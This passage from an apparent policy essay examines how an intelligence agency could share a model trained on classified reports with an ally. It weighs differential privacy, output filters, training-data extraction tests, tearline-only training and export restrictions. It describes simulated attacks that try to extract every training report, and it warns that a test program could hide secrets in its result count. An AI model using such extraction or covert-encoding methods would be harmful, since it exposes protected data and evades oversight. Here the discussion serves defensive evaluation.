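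Feldman takes the opposite view and proposes legal safe harbours, under which an agency would satisfy the rules if it built a model with verifiable privacy protections. These include differential privacy, output filters, simulated attacks before deployment, and logs of the model's output. The proposal rests on the claim that models learn patterns and do not store records. That claim is too strong given how much text researchers have extracted from models, though Feldman accepts that they sometimes memorise passages. The proposal also suits an agency's own use better than a transfer abroad, because B can remove the filters and logs once it has the weights.

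That leaves differential privacy and simulated attacks as evidence for a transfer. Differential privacy gives a strong guarantee only at a small ε, where the model learns few of the facts in individual reports, and it doesn't hide facts about the collection as a whole. Simulated attacks can show that a model leaks, but not that it never will.

#### The evidence an official would need

An official willing to decide on evidence would first want an inventory of the training data listing every record's marking and owner. Without it, nobody would know whom to ask for consent. ICD 505 already requires agencies to track a model's provenance and enter it in a central registry, so an American agency should have much of this information.

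The test results should come from a team that has everything B would have: the weights, the public model that A started from, the reports that B already holds, and enough computing power to retrain the model. The team should target the records that would do the most damage if revealed, not only a random sample. C's 2,000 reports are few enough that A can try to extract every one. ICD 505 lets staff use such malicious techniques against their own systems only if the agency's chief AI officer approves them in advance.

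C is the best judge of whether its reports can be recognised, but letting C query the model would expose A's other reports to C. C could instead write a test program for A to run on a sealed computer, and receive only a count of the reports recovered. Both sides would have to inspect the program first, since C could otherwise write one that encodes A's secrets in the count.

The official would also need a written list of the facts about A's collection that B must not learn, with an estimate of how much the model would add to what B already knows. For the sonar classifier, this list and estimate matter more than any extraction test.

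American agencies have no published standard for any of this. Section 6603 of the 2026 act orders standards for testing AI models in proportion to risk. It lists qualities such as performance, safety, fairness and trustworthiness, but doesn't mention whether a model reveals its training data. NSPM-11 comes closer, calling for measures to assure the confidentiality of AI systems. It gave the National Security Agency and other bodies 120 days to submit standard test methods. Officials will publish these methods only "where appropriate", so an ally may have to accept test results without seeing how the tests were done.

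The evidence required should depend on how the model is shared. Tests are a reasonable basis for letting B query a model on A's computers, because A can end the service if someone finds a new attack. For sharing the weights, the safer rule is the default, under which a model inherits the markings of its training data. A can meet it by choosing the training data instead of arguing that the finished model is safe to share. Intelligence agencies already write "tearline" versions of reports, which leave out the source so that more people can read them. If A trains only on tearlines and other material that B may see, the markings don't prevent A from sharing the weights. A would still have to check the collection as a whole, because 70,000 reports that B may see individually might together reveal how much A relies on intercepts.

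### When the obstacle is what the model can do

The US government can also restrict access to a model that contains no secrets. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls rather than classification rules to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the end of the month. Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed restrictions, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

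Congress may add another step. A bill described in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the director of national intelligence to analyse the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence. The same bill would expand intelligence sharing with Israel and with partners in the Indo-Pacific, and sharing a model trained on intelligence would be both intelligence sharing and an AI export. A could satisfy every supplier of its data and then wait three months for an assessment of whether the model's hacking ability is too great.

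The June episode also affects which form of sharing B will accept. In NSPM-11, the White House told its agencies to make sure no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. An ally that plans its patrols around A's classifier has the same interest, and seeing a model become unavailable for weeks gives it a reason to ask for the weights. A's disclosure officers would much prefer to keep the weights at home and let B send queries.
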